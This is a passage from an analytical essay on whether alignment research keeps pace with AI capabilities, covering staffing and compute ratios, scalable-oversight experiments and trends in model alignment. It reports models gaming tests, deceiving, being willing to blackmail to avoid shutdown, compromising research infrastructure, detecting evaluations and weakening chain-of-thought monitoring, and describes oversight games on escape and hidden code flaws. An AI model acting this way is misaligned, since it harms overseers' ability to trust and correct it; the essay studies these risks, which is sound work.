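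The method also made language models much better products. In January 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, although it didn't know more than GPT-3. This improvement counts as alignment, in the sense of pursuing intended goals, and also as a capability gain, since customers got better answers from a much cheaper model. OpenAI called such models more aligned, and some alignment researchers objected to this use of the word.

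In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that the side effect was predictable. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences across many tasks can make it more capable in general. They suggest teaching models about moral considerations and lasting human goods such as friendship and knowledge, which should add less to general capabilities. They also point out that search engines, advertising systems and translation software already learned from their users. Companies might therefore have eventually applied the idea to language models without alignment researchers, in which case the only spillover was that they did so sooner.

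Once products depended on human feedback, companies had a commercial reason to fund improvements to it, and alignment researchers could use the results. How much this helped alignment is disputed. Ngo writes in *defining alignment research* that people who think alignment is very hard tend to regard most existing research as useless or harmful, while Christiano has defended the work on human feedback. If the method mainly teaches models to look well behaved, capabilities got most of the benefit, even though a headcount would include the people who did the work as alignment researchers.

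### What capability research gives alignment

Some capability research makes systems safer directly. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pre-training, which makes models more accurate but also more robust and easier to monitor. Capability research also makes new alignment experiments possible. Researchers can't study how a model deceives people until a model can do so, and Anthropic's experiment with nine automated alignment researchers needed agents that could run a project by themselves.

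But new capabilities also create work for alignment researchers. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a page of notes on research that serves both fields, mentions models that accept new kinds of input and need new tests, and new model designs that force researchers to change how they study a model's internals. Longer inputs and uploaded documents can give attackers new ways to exploit a model. The same notes say that experience with the latest models speeds up alignment work, which favours researchers at the companies that build them.

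*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if capabilities advance twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to work with AI systems at each level before better ones replace them. Under the spillover formula, if the 2,000 capability researchers became 4,000 and s_a stayed at 5%, alignment's effective input would rise from 200 to 300. With λ at 1, alignment would move 1.5 times as fast and capabilities about twice as fast, so alignment researchers would complete about three quarters as much work per generation of models. Spillovers reduce this loss but never reverse it if s_a stays constant.

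Alignment work may sometimes help capabilities more than the formula allows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems could hold back capabilities, because companies can't make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research. OpenAI's two-week pause after its agents compromised its research infrastructure is a small example. If a few alignment researchers could prevent such pauses, they would speed up the work of thousands of people, and counting only a fraction of their headcount toward capabilities would greatly understate their contribution.

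### Judging a project by both of its effects

Since so much work affects both fields, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose judging safety projects by their effect on each. Researchers would measure how much a method improves a safety score and how much it improves a standard measure of general capability, such as accuracy at classifying images. The aim is to improve what Hendrycks and Mazeika call a safety-capabilities ratio. This ratio compares outputs rather than inputs, so it could be favourable for every project in a field that has hardly any staff.

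The comparison matters because many safety scores rise as models become more capable. In an invented example, a safety score normally rises by one point for every point of accuracy. One project raises the safety score by 6 points and leaves accuracy unchanged, while another raises the safety score by 8 points and accuracy by 5. The second project has the larger safety gain, but ordinary capability research would have produced 5 of its 8 points, so it added only 3. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that the first kind of project is possible with anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without much change in accuracy.

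The proposal is useful for comparing methods that can be tested immediately, but less useful for research whose main effects come later. Ngo notes that physicists who studied the motions of the stars discovered laws that also apply to objects on Earth, and expects major discoveries about neural networks to be useful in many ways too. An experiment on image classifiers can't measure such effects.

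Some researchers reply that they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika disagree. They argue that there are plenty of neglected safety problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce better models. This is a good argument against a safety team building a more powerful model just to study it. The argument is weaker if companies keep their best models to themselves, since a team without access could wait a long time.

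### Whether a favourable ratio is enough

Soares doesn't accept that work is good on balance just because it advances alignment more than capabilities, since extra staff can't make up for lost time on research that has to be done in sequence.

A calculation shows when he is right. Suppose a project gives alignment the equivalent of 100 person-years of research and capabilities the equivalent of 50, a favourable ratio of two to one. The 2,000 capability researchers would have done those 50 person-years of work in about nine days, so dangerous AI arrives nine days sooner. The 100 alignment researchers would have done 2.5 person-years of work in that time. If all alignment work can be divided among many people, alignment therefore gains 100 person-years from the project and loses 2.5.

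In this case the project would break even if it gave alignment only 2.5 person-years, or one for every twenty it gave capabilities, which is the same as the headcount ratio. Even projects that mostly help capabilities can therefore be worthwhile when alignment is small and its work is divisible. The project would need to give alignment more if the lost days came near the end, when researchers have the most useful models to study. If alignment work were ten times as productive then, the project would lose 25 person-years, which is still much less than it gains.

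The result is very different if some of the work is serial. In Soares's model, the serial chains of research finish only a year before very capable AI arrives. One project of this kind uses up nine days of that year and does no harm, but forty use up the whole year. Those forty add 4,000 person-years of alignment research, over four times the divisible work that the model requires, yet one more project would prevent the chains from finishing in time. Each researcher could still truthfully say that their project did far more for alignment than for capabilities.

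So a favourable ratio doesn't show that work is good on balance, but Soares's stronger claim, that most such work does more harm than good, depends on how much of alignment is serial and whether the work brings dangerous AI closer. One reader asked Soares whether building capable AI also has serial steps. If it does, and those steps determine when it arrives, a project that speeds up only the divisible part of capability research doesn't reduce the time left for alignment. Soares also thinks that mainstream results usually change the date less than unusual ones, since someone else would probably have found them within months or years. For the same reason, a mainstream project's contributions to alignment usually make less difference too.

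He makes an exception for some theoretical research that might advance capabilities, partly because he thinks alignment badly needs it. This fits the calculation, because if theory is the part that must be done in sequence, progress on it shortens the chains of serial work.

### Rules for sorting research

To calculate an input ratio, someone still has to decide whether each project counts as alignment or capabilities. In the discussion of Ngo's post, a commenter proposed judging by researchers' intentions, counting research as alignment if it mainly aims to make AI aligned. Ngo objected that some people build frontier models mainly to study their safety, while some of the best interpretability researchers may simply be curious about neural networks. Classifying projects by their effects is no easier. Ngo thinks Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, has done more for alignment than almost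 anyone, but another commenter considered his work nearly irrelevant to it.

Ngo also argues that most machine learning research counts as neither alignment nor capabilities work, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and is unlikely to affect general AI. Excluding it can greatly change a headcount ratio. For example, if there are 100 alignment researchers and 20,000 people in machine learning, the ratio is 1 to 200, but if nine tenths of the 20,000 work on narrow applications and are excluded, it is 1 to 20.

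In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. A more detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which counts compute as capability compute if its use improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that the category is hard to define precisely. Companies would use both AI systems and people to classify the work, and would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute.

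Dean and Larsen's example disclosure gives 64% of all compute to capability research and 4% to other research, a ratio of 1 to 16. They made up these percentages to illustrate the format, so the near match with the ratio from Anthropic's 6% figure isn't evidence of anything. In a second example, from the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) give 19% to capability research and 11% to other research after a deliberate slowdown, or about 1 to 1.7. Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers, so other research gets less than three times as much compute as before, even though its ratio to capability research is about nine times as high.

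The rule is strict because its purpose is to slow capability research. A company with a limit on capability compute would have an incentive to relabel its work as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up AI. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, partly because it would leave companies no way to use their remaining compute on safety. They also say it matters little how the rule classifies work that uses hardly any compute.

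These are sensible choices for enforcing a limit, but they make the resulting figures a poor measure of alignment research. Projects that help both fields are not counted as safety research, and a theorist who needs only a laptop adds almost nothing to the total. A figure disclosed under this rule is therefore closer to a minimum for safety research. If companies instead had to meet a target for safety's share, they would have just as strong an incentive to relabel work, but a loose rule would then overstate safety research.

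### Counting published research

Outsiders can also count what companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The safety share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind. Finke cautions that a paper in an index and a post on a company's front page represent different amounts of work, and that Anthropic's capability teams may simply have become more vocal.

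The method also has trouble with work that advances both fields. Finke rounded each estimate to safety or not safety, so a project with a 55% chance of being about safety counted in full and one with a 45% chance didn't count at all. One reader noticed that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because they appear only on a separate alignment site.

Another reader made the more basic objection that companies rarely publish the research that improves their leading models, but often publish their safety research. Suppose a company finishes 10 safety projects and 100 capability projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects. Safety is then 40% of its publications but 9% of its research. Finke had expected successful capability results to be published after a delay of six months or so, but the reader thought that only private data could settle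 the question. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research.

Secrecy also affects the spillovers. If companies publish safety methods but keep capability methods private, capability teams everywhere can use the alignment research, while alignment researchers at universities and nonprofits can use less of the capability research. The fraction s_a could then be 5% for a safety team inside a leading company and much lower for everyone else.

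### How far the ratio moves

The table applies different counting rules to Dean and Larsen's first example. It assumes that a quarter of the capability compute, or 16% of the total, also advances safety as much as dedicated safety research does, though that quarter is an invented figure. Safeguard classifiers use another 4% of compute in the example.

| What counts as safety | Safety compute | Capability compute | Ratio |
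|---|---|---|---|
| Only research without notable capability effects | 4% | 64% | 1 to 16 |
| The same, plus running safeguards | 8% | 64% | 1 to 8 |
| Shared work split evenly between the fields | 12% | 56% | 1 to 4.7 |
| Shared work counted in both fields | 20% | 64% | 1 to 3.2 |
| All shared work counted as safety | 20% | 48% | 1 to 2.4 |
| All shared work, plus running safeguards | 24% | 48% | 1 to 2 |

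The ratio changes by a factor of eight between the narrowest and broadest definitions. Excluding the cost of running safeguards, which isn't research, it still ranges from 1:16 to 1:2.4. With λ at 0.5 and everything else equal, safety research would move at 25% of the speed of capabilities research at a ratio of 1:16, and at 65% at 1:2.4.

Counting shared work in both fields gives the same result as the spillover formula with s_a at 25% and s_c at zero. Adding a spillover for the same projects to a broad count would therefore count them twice. The narrow count is easier to compare between companies, but only if they exclude the same things. Otherwise, two companies running the same experiments could report ratios of 1 to 16 and 1 to 3.

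## How much work alignment requires

Whatever the counting rule, an input ratio compares alignment only with capabilities. Whether alignment will be ready depends on the required work, R, which is the alignment knowledge that researchers need to make AI of a given capability safe. Alignment keeps pace as long as its stock of knowledge stays at or above R for the most capable systems that exist:

S_a ≥ R(S_c)

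The capabilities stock, S_c, stands in here for how capable those systems are.

Carlsmith describes a similar condition. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range. In the notation above, the range ends at the level of capability where R reaches S_a, so alignment research extends the range.

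Safety comes in degrees, so R depends on the standard chosen, such as a maximum probability of disaster. A stricter standard makes R larger. Each developer also has its own frontier and safety range. If one company employs most of the alignment researchers and another builds the most powerful model, the industry's overall ratio could look adequate while the second company is outside its range.

Carlsmith leaves open how the safety range has been changing, and points out that people who think AI is safe by default might not draw a limit. For them R is zero and any ratio is enough. Everyone else needs a view on how R depends on capability. R could be a fixed total or rise as systems improve. Each generation of models could also need its own new work, and old methods could stop working on stronger models.

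### A fixed amount of work

Suppose that capability researchers must complete an amount of work W_c before dangerous AI arrives, and alignment researchers must complete W_a to make it safe. If we ignore rising difficulty and assume equal productivity, a field with research input L takes a time of W/L^λ to finish. With the same λ in both fields, alignment finishes first if:

(L_a / L_c)^λ > W_a / W_c

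With constant returns (λ = 1), a ratio of 1 to 20 is enough if alignment needs less than 5% of the work that capabilities needs. With λ at 0.5, this threshold rises to 22%, because crowding slows the larger field more.

At constant returns (λ = 1), anyone who infers from a ratio of 1 to 20 that alignment will be late is assuming that alignment requires more than a twentieth as much work as capabilities. One critic of Carlsmith sees no reason to think that the remaining safety work is significantly smaller than the remaining capability work. If the two required equal work, alignment would take 20 times as long as capabilities at λ = 1 and 4.5 times as long at λ = 0.5.

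Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful about what effort could achieve. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites his estimate that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment (extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) to 7%. He thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Both views are judgements, because nobody has measured W_a.

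The staffing ratio needed for alignment to finish alongside capabilities depends on how much work remains in each field. Suppose alignment originally required a twentieth as much work as capabilities but was understaffed in its early years. If capabilities researchers have finished 80% of their work and alignment researchers only 50% of theirs, alignment has an eighth as much work left as capabilities. A ratio of 1 to 20 would have been enough at the start, but the required ratio is now 1 to 8.

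If λ differs between the fields, the absolute sizes of their staffs matter as well as the ratio. Suppose λ is 0.4 in alignment and 0.6 in capabilities, and with today's staff alignment would finish in 10 years and capabilities in 11. If both fields double their staff, alignment speeds up by a factor of 1.32 and capabilities by a factor of 1.52. Alignment then finishes in 7.6 years and capabilities in 7.3, so alignment is late even though the staff ratio hasn't changed.

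Soares's 1,000 person-years of alignment research are a fixed requirement, which researchers have to meet only once, though some of his steps must be done in sequence, and this sets a minimum time that extra staff can't shorten. With a fixed requirement, a pause in capability research can substitute for a better ratio. If alignment needs 20 years and capabilities needs 10, a ten-year pause closes the gap, and so does doubling the alignment staff if λ is 1.

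### What developers will pay for

The required work also depends on how much developers will give up for alignment. They might have to accept worse performance, use more computing power or release later. In a 2019 talk, Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by insisting on alignment. According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the talk is the first recorded use of the term, and Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

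The entry *alignment tax* on the discussion site LessWrong describes two extremes. With no tax, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so developers must choose between unaligned AI and none. Christiano saw two ways to deal with cases in between. Developers can agree to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it, for instance by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align.

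In an invented example, an aligned system costs 60% more to run than an unaligned one, and every 100 person-years of research halves the extra cost. A developer willing to pay 30% more needs 100 person-years of research, while one willing to pay only 10% more needs about 260. A law that made every developer accept the 30% would therefore cut the research needed from about 260 person-years to 100. OpenAI has agreed to pay an extra cost of this kind for safety monitoring, which adds about 20% to its compute costs.

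The amount of alignment work required remains fixed if research that lowers the alignment tax on one system also lowers it on all later systems, but it grows with capability if more capable systems have higher alignment taxes.

### Work that rises with capability

A simple formula for a growing requirement is:

R = k × S_c^κ

Here κ (kappa) is the percentage by which the required work rises when capability rises by 1%, and k is a constant. At κ = 0, the requirement is fixed. At κ = 1, doubling capability doubles the alignment knowledge that safety requires, and at κ = 2 it quadruples it. If alignment has just enough knowledge today, it keeps pace only if:

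g_a ≥ κ × g_c

In the long run, the growth rate of a field's knowledge is proportional to the growth rate of its research input, so if r is the same in both fields, the condition also applies to inputs. The table shows what the condition would require if capabilities staff grew 30% a year.

| κ | Growth that alignment staff needs | Change in the ratio of alignment to capabilities staff |
|---|---|---|
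| 0.5 | 14% a year | Can halve every 5 years |
| 1 | 30% a year | Has to stay constant |
| 1.5 | 48% a year | Has to double every 5 years |
| 2 | 69% a year | Has to double every 2.6 years |

At κ = 1, the size of the ratio determines whether alignment has enough knowledge in the first place, and the trend determines whether it continues to have enough. The rough growth rates given earlier, 21% a year for safety staff and 30–40% for capabilities, would be sufficient only if κ were below a limit somewhere between 0.57 and 0.73. (They leave out AI labour, so they are a poor guide to the next few years.)

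If alignment research has produced more knowledge than is needed, it can grow too slowly for years before it falls short. Suppose the field has twice the knowledge it needs, and that knowledge grows 10% a year while the requirement grows 20%. The surplus would last about eight years. During that time, the latest models could be safe even though alignment knowledge was growing more slowly than the requirement.

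The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks alignment faces a requirement of this kind. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but that the improvement is "not sufficient to match the higher stakes". He wants to speed up alignment by finding ways to turn extra compute into more honest and better monitored models. If he succeeds, alignment could improve as compute grows, and compute has been growing much faster than headcount.

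Nobody has measured κ, so Gan's model has to rely on a calibrated requirement. The value of κ could matter a great deal if AI takes over the research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a world in which AI does all the work and a fixed share of its labour goes to oversight, defined to include alignment, control and monitoring. Capability in this model becomes infinite on a finite date, which is a sign that the model breaks down rather than a prediction.

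For the κ = 1 case, Li and colleagues ask whether the ratio of oversight to capability rises or falls as that date approaches. The ratio falls to zero if λ − β is smaller for oversight than for capabilities, and rises without limit if it is larger. Oversight's fixed share of labour affects the final ratio only if λ − β is the same in both fields.

For capabilities, Li and colleagues use illustrative values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so λ exceeds β by 0.39. If oversight had the same λ but a β of 1.2, λ would exceed β by only 0.2, and oversight would fall ever further behind capability. But the same equations imply that oversight would still meet the requirement for alignment if that requirement rose more slowly than capability, with κ below about 0.84.

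Slowing capabilities isn't always enough either. In another example from Li and colleagues, raising oversight's share of labour towards 100% prevents the explosion and leaves capability growing at a steady rate. Oversight still grows only half as fast, because its λ is 1 and its β is 2. Li and colleagues note that their results concern the end of the process, and that before then a larger share for oversight could still gain time or get oversight past an important threshold. They also say that using this ratio to judge whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption.

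### Work that each generation needs

Some alignment work starts again with every model. Suppose each generation requires an amount of work M, and a new one arrives after every interval T. Researchers then have to complete M within T:

L_a^λ ≥ M / T

If 100 researchers need six months to prepare each generation and the interval between generations is six months, they just keep up. If the interval falls to three months, the field needs 200 researchers at λ = 1 and 400 at λ = 0.5. Work on earlier generations doesn't count towards the new requirement, so the field's yearly output matters more than its accumulated knowledge.

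The interval between generations probably depends on how much goes into capability research. If it does, the condition for keeping pace is the same as for a fixed amount of work, except that alignment research has to meet it for every generation. At λ = 1, a ratio of 1 to 20 would be enough if aligning a generation took less than a twentieth of the work of building it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, which on this view would mean that the company's alignment teams also had to work about twice as fast.

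*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a reason to expect this kind of repetition. It describes two main ways of training models to behave well, one of which is to reward actions that fit a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on whether the training covered the right situations. In one security incident, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task. More capable models enter more unfamiliar situations, so developers have to keep extending the training.

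Pachocki wants researchers to "iteratively build up safety cases for more capable AIs". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use. Parts of an old safety case may carry over to a new model, which would reduce M for later generations. But M could grow if more capable models were harder to test.

Faster releases may require more reliable work as well as more of it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, consider a series of occasions on which people could permanently lose control of AI. If the chance of this is p each time and the occasions are τ years apart, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50% is:

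t = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 10% and τ is six months, t is about 3.3 years. If τ falls to three months, t falls to 1.6 years, even if alignment researchers complete all the usual work for every generation. To get back to 3.3 years, they would have to reduce p to about 5%.

### Methods that stop working

Alignment knowledge may also become obsolete, because methods developed for weaker models can fail on stronger ones. Suppose the field has 1,000 units of useful knowledge and adds 200 a year, while capability doubles every year and each doubling makes 30% of the stock useless. The stock shrinks to 900 after one year and settles at about 667. If capability doubles twice a year, it settles at about 333. To keep the stock at 1,000, the field would have to add 300 units a year with one doubling a year and 600 with two.

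OpenAI has seen something like this with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Developers try not to reward or punish this reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write and can do more without written reasoning.

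He describes a similar weakness in the second main alignment training method, which builds on the good characters and values in models' initial training text. If developers train the model hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good principles to fit those goals. More capability training can therefore undo alignment work that was originally sound.

Other losses could be sudden. Jan Leike of Anthropic writes in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers still rely on being able to read and understand what models produce when they create training data, study failures and check for progress. He expects that many current methods "won't work the same way" once models do things that people can't follow. If he is right, alignment research could progress for years and then lose much of its useful knowledge over one or two model generations.

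Alignment can keep improving after a method stops being sufficient. Barak thinks AI has arguably passed the level at which human supervision was enough to keep it safe, yet alignment has continued to improve because models can monitor other models. He considers this perhaps the most important good news so far in AI safety. This monitoring depends on the models not scheming or colluding with each other. If they started to, even measuring alignment would be hard. Pachocki has ideas for restoring some of what chain-of-thought monitoring has lost, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

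If methods lose their value, the total person-years spent on alignment overstate how much the field knows. A team that spent five years on a method that no longer works may have less to build on than a new team with a better method, though the first team's experience probably helps it find a replacement.

### Leaving the rest to AI

People may not have to do all of this work themselves. Leike argues that people's job is to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than "to align superintelligence directly". Carlsmith has the same initial goal and calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from Leike's earlier writing.

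Carlsmith argues for this route on the grounds that building an aligned expert-level researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and might be possible even if people couldn't build the superintelligence without help. He distinguishes such an "alignment MVP", which might still need human supervision, from a full "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in making the research safe or good.

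On this route, people have to do a smaller, fixed amount of work, even if the total keeps rising. Suppose that aligning superintelligence takes 10,000 person-years at the field's current efficiency, and that AI can take over after the first 500. A hundred researchers would reach that point in 5 years but would need 100 years to do all the work themselves. If AI then supplied the labour of 10,000 researchers, the remaining work would take less than a year at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour makes the field only ten times as fast, so the rest would take 9.5 years.

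Capability researchers would have the same AI labour, so Carlsmith treats a lack of time, compute or staff after reaching an alignment MVP as a serious way for the plan to fail. Even unlimited expert-level research might not be enough. A reader of Soares's argument called the hopeful case "alignment escape velocity", in which people use each aligned generation of AI to work out how to align the next one before anyone builds it.

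Barak disagrees that current alignment is good enough to let AI take over. He expects the field to need many rounds of experiments, rather than a single clever idea that AI could supply. While people wait, companies will keep using AI for increasingly important work, including capability research, so alignment will need to be better and better.

Errors could also accumulate. Anthropic thinks well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, but that today's rare cases of misalignment might also compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. A commenter on Leike's essay worried that closely related models would make the same mistakes, whereas human science has independent research groups that catch errors. The commenter added that every part of a research project involves small judgements, so people couldn't check only a few steps.

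Leike thinks people will be able to check a human-level alignment researcher because its work is in their own field. He reports that his colleagues spent much of 2025 trying to improve how people supervise AI on hard tasks without clear answers, but made little progress. He counts alignment research as such a task, though like Carlsmith, he expects that automating its measurable parts will help a great deal.

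### Supervising a more capable system

Each of these plans relies on weaker supervisors, whether people or AI, to oversee stronger systems. Engels and colleagues tested how the chance of success changes with the gap between the two. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or evade the other:

- In a debate, a judge has to decide which of two AI debaters is right.
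- In Mafia, a group of players tries to find the hidden traitor among them.
- In a coding game, an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has deliberately hidden in a program.
- In a war game, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent normally wins about 9% of the time. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes comparing chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of each game. From these, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised system's general rating were 400 points above the first supervisor's. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a model that passes one round supervises a stronger model in the next.

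Oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the coding game and 9.4% in the war game. The debate figure is only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Success generally fell as the gap widened. This supports the view that current methods become less effective as systems become more capable than their supervisors, so that R rises with capability unless the supervisors improve too.

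But a constant gap doesn't mean a constant chance of success. In debate, Mafia and the war game, general ability improved a model's performance as a supervisor more than its performance as an opponent. The coding game showed the reverse. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds 1 point to supervisors' ratings in a game and 0.5 to their opponents', and both sides gain 400 points of general ability. A 10% chance of success then becomes 26%. If the two slopes were swapped, it would become 3%. (These slopes are invented.)

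Even the coding result is less worrying than it first appears. More capable models were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working flaw.

The experiments measured how particular methods perform with different models, not how much research it takes to improve those methods. A quick change to the rules of a game might raise the success rate a lot, or years of work might barely change it. Engels and colleagues also told the models to deceive, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. A model that had learned to deceive during training might behave quite differently.

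### Whether newer models are easier to align

In most comparisons, newer models behave better than their predecessors. In automated auditing, an AI agent tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and another model judges the result. Leike considers this the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. Anthropic's models improved considerably on it between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

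The improvement came after companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Some of the early models trained this way cheated on tests or showed high rates of deception, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic then added training examples targeting this kind of behaviour, and he reports that it fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. This suggests that a new way of building models increased the need for alignment work, and that a fairly small amount of work met that need within months.

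The trend continued in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, and Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he warns that alignment may not improve fast enough relative to general intelligence.

These comparisons can't show how R depends on capability, because newer models are more capable and also benefit from newer alignment methods. If behaviour improves, alignment may have become easier, or it may have become harder while researchers did more than enough extra work to compensate. Comparing large and small models from about the same time helps separate the two explanations.

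In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models misbehaved 18.5% of the time, the middle one 14.3% and the largest 12.5%. This suggests that greater capability can make alignment easier, perhaps because larger models understand better what people want. But developers may put more alignment work into their largest model, and the results cover only one model family.

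*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a record in which they appeared to have already begun a harmful course of action, and measured how often they refused to continue. It found that release date mattered more than size. Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided continuing about 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. The newer models probably did better because of more recent safety training. If so, the results are evidence that alignment has progressed, not that it requires less work. Most models rarely pointed out the earlier bad behaviour, even when they stopped it.

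Other results suggest that larger models are more fragile. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that larger models were more susceptible, in line with earlier research. Further training largely reversed the damage in the same study. A larger model could therefore behave better at release and still need more protection against later changes.

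Tests with harmful requests also gave mixed results. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and found that attack success rates rose between generations by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, but fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. For GPT, attacks that included images succeeded more often, while text-only attacks succeeded less often. New kinds of input can therefore reopen a problem that developers had begun to solve, as expected if each generation needs its own alignment work.

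Some of the measured improvement may not be real. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave better for that reason. Leike thinks this explains only a small part of the progress in 2025. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the final model was less aware of them and better behaved. But Anthropic saw some concerning signs of test awareness in Opus 4.8. If this awareness grows with capability, test scores will overstate alignment most for the most capable models, whose alignment matters most.

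Better behaviour may also not be enough if people trust models with more. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned release so far, but also as much more capable than earlier models, used more autonomously and better at getting around restrictions. The company judged that it probably posed a greater alignment risk than any of its predecessors. If serious misbehaviour falls from one task in 1,000 to one in 4,000 while people give models ten times as many tasks, there will be 2.5 times as many incidents. The rate would have to fall tenfold to keep the number of incidents constant.

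None of these tests covers systems whose work people can't understand. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, similarly thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned and that the hard part is still to come (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). The steady improvement so far is consistent with alignment requiring modest work at every level of capability, but also with the required work rising steeply at a level no model has reached.

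Researchers could learn more about κ by applying the same alignment methods to models of several sizes and recording how much work each needs to reach the same score. If a model trained with ten times the compute needed three times the work, κ would be about 0.48 for that score, with compute as the measure of capability. The models would have to come from the same period and include some that developers had not already aligned. Only the companies that train those models can readily provide them.

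## What explicit models say when the safety share changes

Nobody has measured how much alignment knowledge safe AI requires, but a model can show what would follow from an assumed answer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote two papers in 2026 that use the same equations to model a single AI lab. One, on allocating compute, is the source of the square-root rule used earlier and examines who should give up chips for safety research. The other, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator could promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI progress.

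### A lab with three uses for its compute

The lab starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and finishes with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The lab's total compute, K, doubles every six months. A share x goes to capability research, a share s goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. Three equations describe what follows:

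capability gained per month = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

safety knowledge gained per month = σ(F) × y(s)

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × capability gained per month] × e^(−S)

- In the first equation, ε does the job that λ did in the growth formula. Gan sets it at 1/2, so four times the compute doubles the pace. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research when models of capability F help to do it, and it rises tenfold over the 18 months.
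- In the second, S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge, and σ is what a month of research adds at the lab's usual safety share. The multiplier y(s) adjusts this for a larger or smaller share.
- The hazard is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, if they haven't lost it already. One part, h, is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, so it builds up with time. The other, k, is the danger of moving to a stronger model. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

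Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

At full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The ratio of safety to capability compute is 1 to 10, a little better for safety than the 1 to 16 implied by Anthropic's 6% figure. In the baseline, σ stays constant, so more capable AI makes capability research ten times as productive but doesn't help safety research. This is a pessimistic assumption, though Gan also tries versions in which σ triples.

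### What a larger safety share buys

Half of the safety learning in the baseline needs no dedicated compute. It might come, for example, from studying models that customers already use. The other half has square-root returns:

y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5%)

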